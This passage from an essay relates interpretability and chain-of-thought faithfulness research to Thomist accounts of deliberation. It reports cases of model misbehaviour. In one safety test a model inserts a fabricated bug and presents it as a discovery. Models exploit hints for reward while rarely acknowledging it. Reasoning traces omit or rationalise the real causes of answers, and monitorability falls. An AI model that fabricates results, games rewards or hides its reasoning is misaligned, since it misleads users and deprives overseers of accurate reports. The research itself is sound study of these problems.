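Medicine is a harder test, because Aquinas says that it requires deliberation. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". Its activations included patterns for gallbladder disorders and for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia patterns, the most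 likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

So the answer depended on a diagnosis that the model never stated, and a rival diagnosis was available, which makes this case closer to counsel than the rhyme. But it was a textbook case, which an experienced doctor would also recognize without an inquiry. In a less clear case, a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are the ones where it worked.

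### A familiar name and an invented answer

The same study suggests how the chatbot might have come to invent its article on chewing gum. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, patterns that make the model decline to answer are active by default, and a familiar name or topic suppresses them. This works well when the model has the answer, as it does for which sport Michael Jordan plays. But when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model lacked the answer. Weakening the patterns for familiarity eventually made it decline to answer.

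People make a similar mistake when they recognize a name and take that recognition for knowledge. The result supports comparing the model to Aquinas's believer, who has relevant knowledge but does not apply it in time. It is weaker evidence that the model was half aware of its mistake, because one pattern can suppress another without any awareness of the conflict.

### A refusal that came at a new sentence

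Lindsey and colleagues also traced an answer in which the model corrected itself. A user had disguised an improper request, and the model began to comply. It apparently did not recognize the request until it had restated the subject in its own words. Patterns associated with harmful requests then became active, but the model finished its sentence before refusing in the next one, which began with "However".

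The researchers think that pressure toward correct grammar and consistency kept the model going to the end of the sentence, and that starting a new sentence gave it an opportunity to refuse. The model had some chance of breaking off earlier. Their method can't fully explain why it didn't, because it doesn't trace what determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.

This result resembles a semi-deliberate act more closely than the others do. Suppose a dinner guest realizes halfway through a sentence that he is giving away his host's secret, but finishes the sentence before adding, "but I shouldn't be telling you this." He began speaking without noticing that he would reveal the secret, and finished with some awareness that he was doing so. A confessor would want to know when he realized and whether he could have stopped.

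The model also changed its answer without anyone pointing out its mistake, whereas the chatbot apologized only when the student questioned its reference. The model's change is therefore better evidence of something like second thoughts. Even so, the activation of a pattern for harmful requests may not count as noticing anything. The experiment shows that relevant information came late and then changed the answer, which could happen in a system without attention.

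The information also had little effect until the model had written something. Even a direct answer can therefore do a little of what a reasoning trace does, although the user sees the false start.

### A word the model disowns

If a model registers some of its own activity, it should be able to report a change that researchers make inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by adding patterns that represent concepts to the activations of several Claude models. To find the pattern for a word, he recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

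With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The ordinary versions of the models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. But when Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the injection.

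Another experiment is closer to the theologians' questions about intention. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. But if he inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the forced answer, it tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for thinking of bread. Inserting the pattern later, during the question about intention, did not have a similar effect.

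This result partly fits Suárez's requirement that a present act follow from an earlier act of will, because the model's answer depended on an earlier state and not only on how the word looked in the conversation.

However, the researcher had inserted both the word "bread" into the model's output and the matching pattern into its activations, so the word did not follow from that state. The model treated the word as intended because the two matched, although it had produced neither. The experiment shows that the model checks whether an output agrees with what came before it, but not that the model intended the output.

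Lindsey suggests that the check may be fairly simple, possibly an estimate of how likely the word was given the model's earlier activations. He also says he has not directly shown that the model represents its own states *as* its own. The result therefore favors something like the continuity of a skilled act, in which a slip stands out because it doesn't fit what the person was doing. A pianist can recognize a wrong note this way without having deliberated about the right one.

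Models are less reliable when they explain how they reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This error is a limited problem, because Anscombe's question is about reasons rather than mechanisms, and few cyclists can explain how they balance. The invented reason for saying "bread" is a more serious problem, because De Haan excludes reasons that did not move the person to act.

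Other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected thoughts in models whose weights are public. Macar and Yang found modest detection rates and no false positives. The ability was absent in models that had only learned to predict text, and emerged in later training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also reproduced the effect in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, but found that models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably say what it was. In those cases, the models tended to name common, concrete things.

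If this holds for Claude too, a detected thought resembles partial advertence at most. The insurance clerk who half notices that a date looks odd also senses that something is wrong without knowing what.

### What a model can hold in mind and report

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain's unnoticed control of posture and breathing with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. Thomists would call the unnoticed processes acts of a man and the plan part of a human act. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division inside language models, using a framework from global workspace theory. This theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many of its specialized processes at once.

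They first had to find which activations a model could put into words. Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the activations at layer *l* for token *t*. For each layer, they calculated

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

where *t*′ is the same token or a later one, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. This measures how a small change at layer *l* typically affects the final layer, now or later. Multiplying the activations by *J*(*l*), and then applying the step that ordinarily turns the final layer into token probabilities, gives a ranking of words that the model is disposed to say at some point. At any moment, about 25 words typically stand out, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part of the activations the J-space.

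The J-space contains steps that never appear in the answer. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared there, although the model wrote only "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

The most useful experiment for the Thomist comparison used passages in Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and gave the model different tasks:

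- Asked what language the passage was in, it said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo where it had previously named Gabriel García Márquez.
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish.

The model therefore uses information about the language in two ways. Continuing the passage doesn't depend on information the model could report, and is like the writer's forming of letters. Naming an author draws on information that the model can also report and apply to other questions, so it is somewhat more like an act done with advertence. Because both are direct answers, a single Thomist class probably won't fit all direct answers.

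People can often pay attention to something they usually do automatically, for example by counting the stairs as they climb. The model did something similar with a text whose lines had a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no count of characters appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the count appeared there and determined the answer.

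Instructions can also affect what the J-space contains. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared there. Telling a model to ignore a topic made the topic less prominent than telling it to concentrate on it, but more prominent than not mentioning it. Similarly, a person who tells herself not to think about the leaking roof while she prays can end up thinking about it more.

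This control is like attention in some respects, but advertence also includes awareness of an act's moral character. One of Anthropic's safety tests is relevant, although it involved a longer programming task, not a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to insert a fabricated one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in its J-space as it announced the change, before it had written any word of that kind.

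The appearance of "fake" in the J-space doesn't establish that the model took it into account, so the model may not resemble the farmer who notices that his words are blasphemous and goes on. "Spanish" also appeared in the J-space when the model was merely continuing the passage, but it had no effect on the result in that case. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether any of this involves experience, which many people would consider necessary for attention in the full sense.

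Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the likeness to a brain is incomplete. A language model has no clearly separate specialized processors, and information moves through its layers in one direction, whereas global workspace theory describes loops in the brain. The paper's method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from outside experts the company invited. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the Anthropic report was still changing during their exchanges, partly in response to their queries. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model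 and concludes that the findings neither demonstrate nor rule out subjective experience in Claude.

### How far a model gets without a trace

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest words from the J-space throughout a model's middle layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. On elementary math problems, the removal harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

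A direct answer leaves limited room for such steps. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, reached the top of the J-space at successively later layers, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the last few layers. A long enough calculation would run out of layers, but a trace lets the model start again from the first layer with each token it writes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a measure of this limit based on the longest chain of calculation that does not pass through readable text.

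Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also measures how hard a task models can do without a reasoning trace. Its measure is the "time horizon", the time a person typically needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Earlier work found that the horizon for software tasks doubles every 182 days when models can write out their reasoning. The paper found that the horizon has grown about half as fast without written reasoning. If both trends continued for two years, the horizon would become about 16 times as long with a trace and about 4 times as long without one.

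The two trends come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The tests without a trace also include some factual questions, which a model may answer from memory. An earlier measurement by Redwood Research used only easy math problems, but it relied on Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long people would take, and its author said that real human times would be better. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass.

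These limits don't excuse every hasty answer. The man with the swollen knee needed the model to connect his heart tablets with blood thinners, and blood thinners with the danger of ibuprofen. A model may well be able to make those two connections in a direct answer, as the preeclampsia case suggests. If it gives him the usual dose, the cause may be a trained tendency to answer the question as he asked it, and better training might correct that without adding a reasoning trace. But if he listed nine medicines and asked for a safe timetable for taking them, even a well-trained model would probably need to write out its reasoning.

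## Evidence on whether reasoning traces determine the answers

A model that writes a long trace before giving the man a timetable for his nine medicines seems to have worked out the timetable in the trace. But there are three possibilities:

- The trace produces the answer. The model writes that two of the drugs interact, and it puts them eight hours apart because of that line.
- The answer comes first and the trace justifies it. The model would have given the same timetable whatever it wrote beforehand.
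- The trace contributes to the answer but omits a real cause. The model checks the drugs against each other, but it also puts one of them at breakfast because the man mentioned that his sister takes hers then. The trace never mentions the sister.

A trace serves as counsel if it produces the answer, but not if the answer comes first. A man who has already decided to buy a boat isn't deliberating when he lists its advantages for his wife, however good the list is. A trace that omits one of the causes of the answer is closer to ordinary deliberation. A woman choosing between two flats has deliberated if she carefully compares the rents and journey times, even if one agent's charm also sways her without her knowing it.

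*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. If the trace contains everything in the question that bears on the answer, then

I(question; answer | trace) ≈ 0

This means that someone who has read the trace can't predict the answer any better by also reading the question. In the example of the sister, the question would still help, so the quantity would be above zero. But a value of zero doesn't prove that the model used the trace. The boat buyer's list also lets his wife predict that he will buy the boat, though it played no part in his decision.

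### Two kinds of test

Researchers test traces in two main ways. One is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace shows that the model used it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this design. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these features swayed the models' answers but did not appear in the traces.

The other is to cut, corrupt or replace the trace and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably between tasks. They also point out that a trace written after the conclusion was settled can still be faithful, just as the boat buyer's list may give the reasons that persuaded him last week.

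A hint test can show that a trace omits a cause of the answer, but not whether the rest of the trace affected the answer. Altering the trace shows whether the answer depends on it, but a trace that affects the answer can still omit other causes.

### Planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding models for correct results raised the acknowledgement rates modestly, then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than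 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The type of hint mattered more:

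| Type of hint | What the prompt claims | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |

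Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. He suggests this may be because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition clearly matters, since the rate for the professor's hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% when Young used a second method that first searched the trace for telltale phrases.

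The two methods differ so much partly because a trace can mention the professor and then give other reasons for his answer. Similarly, a manager might note that the owner's nephew has applied for a job, promise to ignore the relationship, and then find that the nephew is the best candidate, without admitting that the relationship influenced him.

A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. But the figures don't establish that, since final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning.

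Some hints are also legitimate reasons for an answer. If a tag seems to contain the answer key, a model that writes "the key lists C, so C" has considered relevant evidence and reported it. A hint that influences the answer counts against the trace mainly when the trace gives other grounds for that answer.

Newer models' reasoning traces aren't necessarily more informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that its behavior is harder to check from its reasoning.

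### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions. The researchers gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. A model that reasons consistently from the same facts should answer yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

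One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, it answered no 198 times out of 200. In one trace, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no 126 times out of 200. In one trace for this second question, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

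Each trace sounds fairly reasonable on its own. But the model dropped the standard it had used for one question when that standard would have led to "yes" on the other. People often argue this way when they have already reached a conclusion.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a model's answers to a pair of questions as unfaithful only if its accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning toward yes or no on questions of that kind. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was much lower for some models trained to reason, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These figures cover only one kind of unfaithfulness, so they don't mean that nearly all of those models' traces are faithful.

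More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the rate rose slightly. The model invented grounds for answering some questions that it had declined to answer with the smaller budget for lack of information.

The contradictions may instead arise because the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, in which case the trace could faithfully report reasoning from wrong facts. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts alone, such as a different release date for the same film. But in about 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

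A trace can also fail to support a correct answer. On a Putnam mathematics competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for *n* = 2, then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. The answer was right, but the trace contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid.

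### When the answer settles

These tests rely on what models write. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also looked at the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the activations at any point in the trace. They compared the probes with a second language model that could read only the text written so far.

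On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before it could be inferred from the text. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-reader started near chance and improved together.

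The traces also contain some changes of direction that look real. On a question about the Python programming language, the model first favored an answer correct for Python 2. At step 38 it considered Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. More generally, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often, per step, in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout.

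If the model has the answer to an easy question before it goes through the options, going through them isn't counsel. But the answer is no less like a judgment. A doctor who recognizes chickenpox at a glance has judged, even if she then talks a student through the alternatives.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call a software tool. A probe predicted the decision before the model had written any of its trace, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

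The researchers also changed the models' activations to push them toward or away from using a tool. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play the song. When pushed toward using the tool, it reinterpreted the request in its trace and set the volume to 100. At the strongest setting on one test, the push reversed 62% of decisions when the model wrote a trace, but only 29% when it didn't. The trace seems to have helped the push succeed, although it could have exposed the mistake.

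This is good evidence that a trace can rationalize an outside influence. It is weaker evidence that the model normally decides before it reasons, because the researchers kept applying the influence while the model wrote its trace. An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the model has already decided. Before a regular customer opens the menu, a waiter may know that she will order the soup.

A strong probe signal may also reflect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision about its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested probes just before a small model mentioned a candidate answer that it would later reject. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In a different model on different questions, however, Han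 and colleagues found that the final answer gave the stronger signal.

Other results place the decision at different points. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a question for which a small model already ranked "Canberra" as the top word at the question mark, before its trace had named Australia. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for a model's decision did little better than a guess based on the text for three-quarters of the trace, then scored 0.976 at the end. The trace may have stated the decision by then, so the probe may only have been detecting that statement.

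Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided this problem by cutting the trace. They stopped it after each sentence, made the model answer, and measured its confidence *p*. The gain from sentence *i* is

Δ(*i*) = *p*(*i*) − *p*(*i* − 1)

Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that raises confidence the most the commitment boundary. If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.91 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence, which adds 0.66. In one set of traces from gpt-oss-20b, the gain at the boundary was typically 4.6 times the next largest. That model reached the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its traces, while a Gemma model reached it after 13% to 23%.

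Before the boundary, a model sometimes confidently gave one or more other answers, then abandoned them. After it, the model often kept hedging and rechecking, but its answer hardly changed. By contrast, *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that commitment to an answer built up over much of the trace in its task, with a jump when the model first tried a possible solution.

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the answer. This seems too strong, because 28% of answers changed when the researchers corrupted half the numbers after the boundary. A check can be real even if it finds nothing wrong. A man who counts his change and finds it correct pockets it as he would have anyway, but he would have complained if it had been short.

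They also studied only traces that had improved the model's answer. The model could not have confidently settled on those answers before it started, so at least part of the reasoning in each trace contributes something the model lacked.

### Whether hard tasks make the trace more necessary

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether reasoning traces determine the answers by planting errors in them. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, changed one step of the trace, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model then either ignored the error, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer.

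| Task | Accuracy without interference | Followed the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared errors of the same kind. Changing a number misled the model in 3.9% of school mathematics cases but 64.5% of harder arithmetic cases. The effect therefore seems to come mostly from the task.

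Other experiments suggest that models rely on the trace when they have no ready answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that models relied on the trace more in languages with less training material, especially on questions that require knowledge. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used short reviews with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Three models that usually depended little on their steps needed them in 28% to 35% of these cases. A fourth needed them on every task, even for one-word reviews. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found differences between models on identical tasks, so task difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

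The general pattern fits Aquinas's view that counsel belongs to doubtful matters. A model that hardly uses its trace for a simple sum resembles a writer who doesn't deliberate about how to form his letters. The conflicting review is a small example of a matter that calls for counsel, since it contains reasons on both sides.

However, when a model follows a planted error, we learn only that its answer depends on the trace. A good deliberator would notice the error. Suppose someone secretly changes a figure in an accountant's notes. If she copies it into her total, she has relied on her notes without checking them. If she writes "that can't be right" and corrects it, the change doesn't affect her total because she was paying attention.

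An unchanged answer may therefore mean either that the model ignored the error or that it corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model judge which of these the small model had done, but the judge's estimates of the share of ignored errors ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Planted errors led to fewer wrong answers in a model with further training in reasoning, so a lower rate of wrong answers doesn't always mean that the trace matters less.

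### People who misreport their reasons

People also give false accounts of why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

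In the choice-blindness experiments that Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Claude did something similar when it accepted the planted word "bread" as its own.

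People who make these mistakes may still have deliberated. A shopper may have felt all four pairs of stockings and honestly thought the last was softest. Its position affected the result of her comparison, but she still compared the pairs. Aquinas allows for such influences on human choice. By Anscombe's test, the position was a cause of her choice but not one of her reasons.

Participants' explanations for the switched photographs reveal even less about how they made the original choice. A participant may have compared the two faces carefully or gone by a first impression before the experimenter handed him the wrong photograph. His explanation was false either way, because he was explaining a choice he never made.

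An unfaithful trace doesn't disprove deliberation in a model either, but the cases differ somewhat because the shopper gave her reasons after choosing, whereas a trace comes before the answer and may help produce it. We also have other grounds for believing that people deliberate, so one false report gives little reason to doubt it. For a model, the trace is most of the evidence. If the answer would have been the same whatever the trace contained, the trace gives no reason to think the model compared alternatives, though it may still have done so in its activations, as it seems to have done with the pregnant woman's symptoms.

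A trace that leaves out a hint may still have helped determine the answer, as the woman's comparison of rents and journey times may have helped determine her choice. A failed hint test therefore weakens the analogy with deliberation less than an answer that stays the same however researchers alter the trace. An unchanged answer does not weaken the analogy if the model kept it by correcting the planted error, since catching mistakes is part of deliberating well.
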